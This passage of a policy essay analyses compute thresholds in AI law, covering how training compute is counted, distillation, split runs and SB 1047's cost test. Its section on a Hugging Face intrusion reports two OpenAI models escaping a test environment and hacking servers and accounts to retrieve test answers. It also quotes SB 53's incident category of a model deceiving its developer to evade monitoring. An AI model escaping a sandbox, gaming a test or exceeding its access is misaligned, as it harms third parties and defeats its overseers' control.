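Its developers had described it in July 2023, so at least one biological model was over the threshold before Biden signed the order. Others followed, including Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, which took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

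The word "primarily" is the weak point, because the order did not specify whether to measure the share of biological data in tokens, compute or some other way. A developer whose data were 60 per cent protein sequences faced a limit of 10^23, but could have raised it a thousandfold by adding enough ordinary text to bring the share down to 40 per cent. This hardly matters in a reporting rule, but in a ban it would give developers an easy way to relabel a run. Outsiders would also struggle to find the runs, because about 33 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10^23 operations in three months, and many university departments could afford that.

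The AI Act, SB 1047 and SB 53 have no equivalent. The European and Californian definitions also require a model to be general in what it can do, so a model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside them at any size.

### How 10^26 spread

Later American drafters mostly copied the executive order's 10^26. SB 1047 used it in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Both bills also kept the order's slightly odd phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which appears in the California Department of Technology's published definitions for its yearly review of SB 53. In January 2025, the Biden administration used 10^26 to define "controlled models" in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls. The Trump administration abandoned the framework a few months later, having already revoked the executive order, but the number remains in SB 53.

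*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts whom Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, found training compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures but recommended combining it with others. The California legislature combined it with a revenue test for the heavier duties. It also made the compute threshold more important, because an amendment listed in an Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 removed foundation models below the threshold from the bill entirely.

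New York's RAISE Act used a similar threshold. It originally also had a cost test and covered distilled models, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both with California's wording. Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, have the same threshold. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have now all enacted their laws. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists training above 10^26 operations as one of six indicators of a large AI company. The others include a valuation above $10 billion and more than 500 AI employees.

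Copying helps companies, which can use one calculation in every state. But it also means that these laws' agreement on 10^26 is no evidence that the number is right. The Center for Data Innovation complains that the definitions lack a strong technical basis. That is true, but the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests lacks one too, and a somewhat arbitrary number can still work if it is roughly right.

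### How many models are above each threshold?

The most detailed forecast is *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models. Epoch AI found that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

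To make the projection, Epoch AI first estimates the largest training run in each future year from the money spent on hardware, the computing speed that a dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest much as they were between 2010 and 2024, with a few close to it and many far below. Finally, it estimates how many notable models developers will release each year, draws that many at random from the distribution, and counts those above the threshold.

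The number of models above the threshold rises quickly mainly because the threshold is fixed. In the median scenario, the number of notable models grows by only 18 per cent a year, but the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. After five years, the largest run is about 2,000 times bigger, and a threshold that once caught only the top few models falls within the range of compute that many models use.

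Epoch AI's other scenarios show how uncertain the forecast is. If investment stalls and only one or two companies keep building at the largest scale, about 10 models exceed 10^26 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment booms and spreads across many companies, the figures are 80 and 528.

The projection also covers fewer models than a law might. Epoch AI counts only publicly known models that meet its criteria for being notable. It counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, are a single entry. The notability criteria exclude many models far below the frontier. At least 324 models probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2025, and Epoch AI considered 156 of them notable.

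The best forecast for the European threshold is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Both forecasts date from spring 2025 and assume that developers will keep enlarging their training runs at roughly the historical rate.

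### Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed figures that cast doubt on this assumption. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and that much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms. Leading companies usually keep these figures secret, and he acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors.

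McCandlish clarified that the low figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 (estimate) | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | About 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 (estimate) | No | No |
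| Grok-3 | February 2025 | Over 10^26 (estimate) | Yes | Yes |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Under 10^26 | Not disclosed | No |

"Most" allows for exceptions, which may be the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter under the LessWrong post, thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably exceeded 10^26. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because training one model above the threshold is enough. But the law's transparency and incident reports cover only frontier models, so they would not cover the smaller Claude models, even those that were ahead of every competitor at release.

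The disclosure also suggests that the number of models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 is lower than the 30 or so in Epoch AI's median projection, perhaps closer to the 10 in its conservative one. This is only a guess, because Anthropic is one company. McCandlish thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, who may have needed more than 10^26 to get similar results.

AI companies have started to discuss other measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on the same day as McCandlish's statement, gives Anthropic's figures for pre-training loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that companies use this measure to set limits for themselves. Unlike a compute limit, a limit on loss would account for better pre-training algorithms. But as Kaplan points out, pre-training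 loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, so it would also miss much of the recent progress.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

McCandlish gave an example of what a compute threshold can miss. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one already public and one unreleased, broke out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A California Assembly committee's analysis, quoting Politico, describes 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, in which the models moved from a first foothold on the internet into Hugging Face's servers to retrieve the answers to a test. They also got into accounts on several other services before Hugging Face noticed.

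OpenAI itself disclosed the intrusion. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's government said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on 10^26 FLOP. The law's text suggests a different reason, or at least an additional one.

In the version that the California Legislature passed, only four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

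1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

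The intrusion injured nobody, and nothing suggests that the damage approached $1 billion. The only remaining ground is deception of the developer. A prosecutor could perhaps have argued that breaking out of a test environment qualifies, but would have had to show both deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. So the definition of an incident would probably have excluded the case even if both models had used far more than 10^26 operations.

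The compute threshold may have been a second obstacle. All four definitions apply only when a frontier model is involved, so if both models were below 10^26, California could not have required a report regardless of what the models did. OpenAI keeps its training compute secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were below the threshold.

The amendments proposed afterwards mostly fit the first explanation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to count conduct as a serious incident if it could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Neither change would help if the models had been too small to count as frontier models. Senator Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, which had the same compute threshold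 but a broader definition of an incident that included a model acting on its own without a user's request. California's governor has since published recommendations that include wider incident reporting.

### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, and McCandlish's disclosure is the best argument for doing so. A law meant for frontier models works badly if it leaves out most of the models a leading company releases in a year.

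David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November 2026, four days before the disclosure. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his objection that the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. He argued that it would therefore impose rules meant for the most advanced AI on smaller firms and independent developers, who cannot absorb the costs as easily as rich companies.

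The hundredfold gap looks much too large for most Claude models. If they took less than 10^26 operations to train, they exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, and some may be only slightly above it. Sacks may be right about the very largest models, but a threshold of 10^26 catches those.

The worry about small firms is more reasonable. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million hours on an H100 at 40 per cent utilisation, which costs between $14 million and $21 million at $2 to $3 an hour, a typical rental price in 2025. Hobbyists and university groups don't spend that much on a training run, but a well-funded start-up might, and a legal and safety team could be a serious expense for a company with 30 employees. Anthropic's proposal is meant to avoid this by applying only to large developers. Most of the firms that Sacks wants to protect would be exempt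 if Congress kept that condition, but his objection would be much stronger without it.

Any company that sells its models in Europe is already subject to the AI Act's 10^25 threshold. An American threshold at the same level would give such a company more paperwork for models it already has to evaluate.

Critics of Anthropic often suspect it of favouring rules that hurt its competitors. McCandlish answers that a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because efficient training keeps its models below 10^26. That is a fair point, but Anthropic already does much of what such laws require, so covering more of its models would add less work for it than for a company starting from nothing.

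For a law that only requires transparency, the case for 10^25 seems stronger. Covering harmless models imposes a modest burden, and a condition on company size can limit even that. The case for 10^26 could strengthen if Congress goes further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would set up a regulator for advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. A start-up could survive having to publish a safety framework more easily than months of waiting for permission.

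### A bare number as a prohibition

A ban based only on a compute threshold would do well on three of the five tests. Developers could calculate in advance whether a planned run is legal, and they could not exempt themselves, because the number leaves nothing to their judgement. The ban could also take effect before a run ends, provided it prohibits exceeding the limit and doesn't apply only to finished models.

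Anthropic's disclosure made outside checking look harder. Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but after the disclosure considered a figure about a quarter as large. With a limit of 10^26, an inspector relying on the first estimate would have accused Anthropic of breaking it, while one relying on the second would have cleared the company. Public information is therefore not good enough for enforcing a ban, and inspectors would need access to the developer's records or machines. A compute limit alone also doesn't prevent a developer from splitting training into runs that each stay under it.

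The most serious difficulty is that the threshold can be set at the wrong level. If governments had banned training above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025, Anthropic could still have legally trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so the ban would not have been much of a pause. It might have stopped the largest models, but perhaps not for long. Nesov's rough guess is that training Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then make training about three times as efficient. On those figures, a developer could now train an equally capable model with about 10^26 FLOP.

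Drafters could choose a lower threshold, as Sanders and Casar did with 10^25 and MIRI's researchers did with 10^24, but smaller runs are easier to hide. At 40 per cent utilisation, performing 10^26 operations in three months takes about 32,500 H100s, compared with about 3,250 for 10^25 and 325 for 10^24. Very few companies own 32,500 such chips, and their data centres are hard to hide. Far more organisations have 325, so a ban at 10^24 would need inspectors in many more places.

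## Which computation counts towards the total?

A company building a large model uses compute to pre-train it, improve it with reinforcement learning, generate some of its training data with older models, and test it. The company also runs experiments, many of which fail. Whether the model exceeds 10^26 operations can depend on which of these activities count towards the total.

A hypothetical company pre-trains a model with 500 billion parameters, using 8 × 10^25 operations, and spends another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. One of its older models uses 1 × 10^25 to write training text, known as synthetic data. The company then distils the finished model into a smaller "student", whose own training takes 6 × 10^24. Pre-training alone is below the American threshold of 10^26, but pre-training and reinforcement learning together exceed it, at 1.2 × 10^26.

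### The wording of the four instruments

Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has the shortest clause. It covers any model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations and has no rule about which training stages count. In ordinary English, a model that went through pre-training and reinforcement learning was trained using both, so the order would probably have covered the company's large model.

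The Commerce Department made it less clear whether compute from different stages of training adds up when it proposed detailed rules. Its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would have required reports from anyone conducting a "training run" above 10^26 operations. It defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", with examples from both pre-training and fine-tuning. A company could therefore have argued that pre-training and reinforcement learning were separate processes, and that neither reached 10^26. Trump revoked the order before the department made the rule final, so nobody settled the question.

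SB 1047 dealt with later training in a separate clause. In AGORA's copy of the bill, a covered model is either one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations or one created by "fine-tuning a covered model" with at least 3 × 10^25. Each clause also had a cost condition. The fine-tuning clause does not cover the company's model. Reinforcement learning took 4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the 3 × 10^25 minimum, but the base model took only 8 × 10^25 and so was not a covered model.

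The outcome would then have depended on whether "trained using" covered further training as well as initial training. The better reading seems to be that it did. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained covered model or a derivative of one, so further training of a smaller model was ordinary training, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26. But a company planning the run could not have been sure that a court would agree, because the bill had a separate clause for fine-tuning and its definition of a developer referred to "initial training", both of which suggest that the main clause meant initial training only.

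Under SB 53, the total explicitly includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model. The company's large model is at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the law covers it. The list does not include the computation used to generate synthetic data. Because the clause uses "shall include", the list may not be complete and a regulator could try to add that computation, but most companies would probably leave it out.

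The European Commission has to interpret the AI Act's phrase "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". The company's model passes the European threshold of 10^25 an eighth of the way through pre-training, so it exceeds the threshold under any counting rule. The choice of rule matters for models near 10^25, and it would matter much more if a ban used the same method at a higher limit.

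### What the Commission adds up

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what "cumulative" means. As a general rule, providers should include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The guidelines do not bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

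| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights go into the new one, for example through averaging | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
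| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Under the Commission's method, the company's large model comes to 1.3 × 10^26, including 10^25 for synthetic data. That 10^25 makes no difference here, but it could for another company. If a company used 7 × 10^25 on pre-training, 2.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 10^25 on synthetic data, its total would be 1.05 × 10^26 under the Commission's method, but 9.5 × 10^25 if synthetic data were left out, as it probably is under SB 53. With a ban at 10^26, the project would be a crime only if synthetic data counted.

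The European Commission counts the compute used to generate some discarded data, but not all of it. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Failed experiments in generating synthetic data don't count if the developer throws away the results. A developer that generates ten batches and uses one could therefore call the other nine discarded samples, which count, or failed experiments, which don't. Under a ban, that choice could determine whether the project is allowed.

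The exclusion for public synthetic data is a bigger loophole. The Commission excludes this data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. That is reasonable for text a developer finds on the web, but a developer knows which data it generated itself. The company in the example could publish its synthetic data before training and deduct 10^25 operations from the total. Having to give competitors useful data would deter it somewhat, but perhaps not enough if the alternative is cancelling the run. A ban should count the compute that a developer or its affiliates used to generate training data, even if they have published the data.

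The Commission also excludes repeated calculations. Training programs often discard intermediate results to free memory, then calculate them again when needed. Doing this throughout the model adds about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so the chips do about a third more work. An estimate based on parameters and tokens leaves this work out, while one based on chip-hours may include it. Excluding it brings the two estimates closer together.

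The strongest part of the Commission's guidelines for a ban is their broad definition of a single model. A model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and anything the provider does to it afterwards, or has others do on its behalf, counts as further development of the same model. A company therefore cannot restart the count by renaming the model after reinforcement learning.

### The 30 per cent margin

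The European Commission lets providers estimate compute from the chips they used, from the size of the model and its data, or in any other way, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. They must document their assumptions and give the figure to two significant digits in their notification.

A reported total of 1.3 × 10^26 could therefore mean anything from 9.1 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26. This uncertainty does no harm when the threshold is 10^25, because the whole range is above it. With a ban at 10^26, a developer could report 7.7 × 10^25 in good faith when the actual total had reached the limit. One solution is to forbid any run whose highest plausible total exceeds the limit. Developers who measure badly would then have to plan smaller runs, which would give them a reason to measure well.

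The margin is mainly useful before training, when plans may change. Once training is under way, a developer can count almost exactly how many tokens the model has processed. A ban could allow a rough estimate in the application and still require the developer to stop at a precise number of tokens.

Some counting conventions change the total by a factor of two, and the statutes do not specify which to use. Chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step. In its Federal Register proposal, the Commerce Department counted this step as two operations, "consistent with industry conventions". A company that counted it as one would calculate 6 × 10^25 operations for a model instead of 1.2 × 10^26. The Commission has no explicit rule on this, but its formula of six operations per parameter per token only works if the multiplication and the addition count separately.

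The number format can have the same effect. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the European Commission counts every operation equally whatever the precision. An inspector who knows only the chip-hours and assumes the wrong format will therefore be off by a factor of about two. Chip makers also advertise a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The Commerce Department proposed that companies ignore that figure when measuring computing clusters. These points are easy to write into a ban and should be included.

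### Integers

The three American instruments refer to "integer or floating-point operations". Article 51 of the EU AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. On a literal reading, integer operations do not count towards the European total, so a developer could lower its total by using them.

For pre-training, this is mostly a theoretical problem, because the adjustments to a model's parameters vary enormously in size and floating-point formats handle that better than integers of the same length. Developers do commonly use 8-bit or 4-bit integers to run finished models, where small errors matter less. Generating synthetic data and generating the attempts in reinforcement learning both require running a finished model.

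Suppose the company uses integer arithmetic to generate all of its synthetic data and to run the attempts in reinforcement learning, which account for half of that stage's computation. The European count then falls by 3 × 10^25 operations, to exactly 10^26. The project would be legal under a ban on anything "greater than" 10^26.

The European Commission could argue that Article 51 uses floating-point operations only as a unit, much as a law might measure the power of an electric motor in horsepower. The Commission also wrote that "all operations should be counted equally", although the rest of that sentence is about floating-point precision. A court might well accept this reading for a duty to evaluate a model, but it would be less comfortable relying on it to send someone to prison.

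The American wording, "integer or floating-point operations", avoids any argument over whether integer operations count. The Commerce Department's draft went further and counted "computational operations", with integer and floating-point operations only as examples. That is probably the best phrase for a ban, because it would also cover any new number format that is neither integer nor floating-point.

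### Changing somebody else's model

The rules so far assume that one company does everything. When a second company trains the model further, the European Commission normally treats it as the provider of a new model only if

modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute

The limit is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model. A fixed limit would cover small changes to large models and miss big changes to small ones. The Commission expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to change the model significantly, but acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large.

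The AI Diffusion Framework, the abandoned American export controls of January 2025, used a similar proportion. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, those rules covered a closed model built on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total. Additional training that makes up a quarter of the total is equal to a third of the original training.

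A company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original model's training compute has to document only the modification and the new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified one is too, and the modifying company must also notify the Commission and evaluate and reduce risks.

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the Commission also set fallback limits for companies that neither know the original figure nor can estimate it. The fallback is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models. The Commission usually considers a model that generates language to be general-purpose above 10^23. For a base model trained with 8 × 10^25, the limit based on its actual compute is about 2.7 × 10^25. Customers who can't estimate that compute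 because the developer keeps it secret face the fallback of 3.3 × 10^24, which is eight times lower.

The one-third rule would be dangerous in a ban because a model could pass the limit in steps. One company could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and sell it to an unrelated company, which adds 2.5 × 10^25. The total of 1.05 × 10^26 is over the limit, but the seller's model was below it, and the buyer is not normally a provider because it added less than a third. Each further buyer could add nearly a third of what it received, and after three buyers the total would be almost 2.4 times the original. The guidelines have no rule for such a chain. The Commission could still intervene, because the one-third figure is only an indication and the underlying test is whether the model changed significantly, but a developer could not be sure in advance whether its plan was legal.

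### The student model

The student's own training took 6 × 10^24 operations, below all four thresholds. If the teacher's training also counted, the total would be 1.26 × 10^26 under SB 53's method and 1.36 × 10^26 under the Commission's.

SB 53 has no rule on distillation, and the total may depend on how the company made the student. If the company trained a new network on the teacher's answers, it did not modify an earlier model, and only the 6 × 10^24 counts. If it instead pruned the teacher, removing parts of it, and then trained what remained, that looks like a material modification of a preceding model, so the teacher's original run counts too. Two students of the same size and ability could have totals that differ by a factor of 21.

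The European Commission makes a similar distinction. It expressly leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, but it includes earlier training when the new model reuses existing weights. It also includes the work of writing the training data, unless that data is public, and this can be the largest item. Suppose the student has 50 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

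The teacher has 500 billion parameters and needs about two operations per parameter to write a token. If it wrote all the student's training data, that took

2 × 500 billion × 20 trillion = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

The student's European total is then 2.6 × 10^25, well above the 10^25 threshold, even though none of the teacher's training counts. The student crosses the threshold once the teacher has generated 4 trillion tokens, a fifth of the data. A developer who counted only the student's own training would miss this.

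Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary, reads the guidelines differently and concludes that a smaller variant of a large model counts as general-purpose if the large one did. That is hard to reconcile with the explicit exclusion of the teacher's training, but it fits the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle, under which a provider's later work on a model, possibly including distillation, does not create a new model. The Commission should clarify this because the two passages could give opposite answers for the same student model.

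The results for the whole example are as follows, for a student that the company trained from scratch.

| | Total for the large model | Above the threshold? | Is the student above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 1.2 × 10^26, if both stages count | Probably | No |
| SB 1047 | 1.2 × 10^26, or 8 × 10^25 if only initial training counts | Unclear | No |
| SB 53 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
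| EU AI Act | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes | Only if the teacher wrote enough unpublished data for it |

A ban that didn't count the compute used to train a teacher model would let a company train one model almost to the limit, use it to teach a second, and then train the second almost to the limit too. If passing on the first model's abilities takes only a tenth of the compute that the first model needed to learn them, the second model gets most of the benefit of two full runs.

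Counting the compute of every teacher model creates a different problem. The web now contains a great deal of chatbot text, so nearly every new language model is trained partly on the output of models above the limit. A developer who deliberately uses another company's model as a teacher usually cannot find out how much compute was used to train it. A strict rule would forbid small models whose developers could not have known they were breaking the law.

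Drafters could count the teacher's training only when the same company or an affiliate carried it out. Such a company has the figures, and it can also most easily restart the count by training a student. Some supporters of a pause might not mind students of other companies' models, because a student seldom surpasses its teacher and the teacher already exists. That argument is reasonable for plain distillation but much weaker if the developer then adds a large amount of reinforcement learning, although that training would at least count towards the student's own total.

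### Splitting a run

SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines make it hard for a developer to stay under the threshold by splitting its work into stages. SB 53 names the later stages, and the Commission treats them all as part of the same model's lifecycle. The executive order and SB 1047 used the word "trained", which would have left room for argument about whether later stages counted.

A developer can also divide the work among several models. It might train four copies on different data, using 3 × 10^25 operations for each, and then average their weights. The European Commission would count all four, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 refers to "the original training run" in the singular, so a developer could argue that each copy had its own total.

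Splitting between companies is the hardest to stop, and SB 53 has a gap here. If the company in the example sold its pre-trained model to another company, which then carried out the reinforcement learning, the finished model would be a frontier model because its total includes the original run. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The seller used 8 × 10^25 operations and the buyer 4 × 10^25, so neither met the threshold alone. A court could treat the buyer as having used the whole amount, since the counting rule includes the original run. On a literal reading, though, there is a frontier model but no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish or report anything.

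It might not matter if the two companies had the same owner, because SB 53 adds up the revenues of affiliates but its definition of a frontier developer has no such rule for their compute. SB 1047 was better on this point. According to AGORA's copy, a "person" included a "group of persons acting in concert", so a prosecutor could have treated cooperating companies as one developer.

A ban would probably work best if the count followed the weights instead of the company. Each set of weights would have a running total of every operation that went into it, and into any earlier weights that it came from, no matter who performed them. A buyer of the example's base model would start at 8 × 10^25 and could add only 2 × 10^25 under a limit of 10^26. The total would also include synthetic data that the developer or its affiliates generated, and the training of their own teacher models. Developers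 could still calculate it before starting, and moving work to another stage or another company would gain them little. (A yearly cap on all of a company's training compute would also make splitting less useful, but that is a different rule, because it limits companies and not models.)

A running total would still need an exception, such as the MIRI researchers' separate limit for post-training, to allow corrections to models already above the limit.

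### Records for an inspector

To check a running total, an inspector would need records that most existing rules do not require developers to hand over:

- the origin of every set of weights, including any that the developer bought or downloaded
- the number of active parameters and the number of tokens processed in each stage
- the attempts that the model wrote during reinforcement learning, with their lengths
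- the synthetic data that the developer generated, including discarded samples, and which model wrote it
- the type of chip, number format and hours for every large job, including jobs that the developer considers exempt

Records of exempt jobs are essential because a developer could hide training among them. Suppose the chip logs show that a data centre performed 2 × 10^26 operations over several months, while the developer reports 1.3 × 10^26 for its model. The other 7 × 10^25 might have gone into evaluations, failed experiments and answering customers' questions, or into more training. An inspector could check the customer use against bills, but would have to sample the experimental jobs and check whether any of the resulting weights or data ended up in the model.

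SB 53 would give an inspector little information about training compute. It requires a developer's transparency report to include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. An inspector in the EU would have more to work with, because providers report a compute figure and must document how they reached it. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

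The Commerce Department's abandoned proposal was closest to what a ban would need. The text in the Federal Register would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs planned for the next six months and to answer the department's questions within 30 days. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which also allows the government to inspect a company's books and premises and to take sworn testimony. The department expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies, few enough for officials to question each one in detail.

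Those powers would not reach a foreign developer whose weights an American company had downloaded. If that developer never published its training compute, the American company could not work out how much further training the ban allowed. A regulator could solve this by publishing an official figure for each widely used open-weight model and accepting that figure even if later evidence showed it was too low.

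## What did SB 1047's cost test add, and why did SB 53 use revenue instead?

According to AGORA's copy of the bill, SB 1047 would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing power also cost more than $100 million. That cost was based on the "average market prices of cloud compute" when training started, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The clause on fine-tuning had its own $10 million threshold, priced in the same way. From 2026, both thresholds would have risen each year with California's consumer prices.

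The clause counted only the cost of computing power, not salaries or data. A developer with its own data centre had to estimate that cost from what others paid to rent similar machines. The Chinese company DeepSeek used much the same method in December 2024, when it multiplied the 2.79 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour and got $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments.

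### Reassurance for start-ups

The bill originally had no cost condition. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recall that critics mostly worried that a fixed compute threshold would cover far more than frontier models as computing got cheaper. The $100 million condition was added to address this. A state agency could have changed the compute figures from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for lawmakers, calls the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models costing more than $100 million. *Guide to SB 1047*, a favourable commentary, likewise opens by telling readers that the bill is not about them if they spend less than $100 million on training, or $10 million on fine-tuning,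 unless they rent out a very large computing cluster.

A model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, so the cost test could only exclude models from the bill. The amendments that introduced it also removed a clause covering smaller models of similar capability. The test was a sound way to assure small firms that the bill would not cover them, since any company that can spend $100 million on computing for a single model can also afford lawyers. Its weakness was that the cost of a given training run changes from year to year.

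### What 10^26 operations cost

An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so a run at the threshold takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, the run costs $139 million, and SB 1047 would have applied. Below $1.44 an hour, the same run costs less than $100 million and would have fallen outside the law. A chip that is twice as fast for the same rent would also have taken the run outside the law, because it needs half the hours and the cost falls to $69 million.

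In 2025, an H100 cost less than $2 an hour on some online marketplaces and about $4 at Amazon. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly halves an H100's hours, and Nvidia's newer B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100 in the same format, though it also costs more to rent. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cost of 10^26 operations is:

| Chip and number format | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | At $3 | At $4 | Rent at which the run costs $100 million |
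|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 69 million | $139 million | $208 million | $278 million | $1.44 |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 million | $69 million | $104 million | $139 million | $2.88 |
| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | $62 million | $93 million | $123 million | $3.24 |

A developer could therefore escape the bill's coverage by switching chips or number formats while performing the same number of operations. Real runs are often less efficient, which raises their cost. At the rate Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, 10^26 operations would take about 81 million H100-hours and cost $162 million at $2 an hour. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, roughly estimated in early 2024 that a run of that size would cost $70 million. If he was right, a run just above 10^26 operations already cost less than the bill's threshold when the bill reached Newsom.

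The two conditions together amount to a single threshold that can move:

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and the number of operations that $100 million buys

At $2 an hour for H100s using 16-bit numbers, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations. That is below SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26, so the compute threshold determines which models are covered. If a dollar buys 30 per cent more operations each year and the cost threshold rises with consumer prices at 3 per cent a year, the cost test becomes the stricter one after a little more than a year. After five years, the law would cover only models trained with more than about 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

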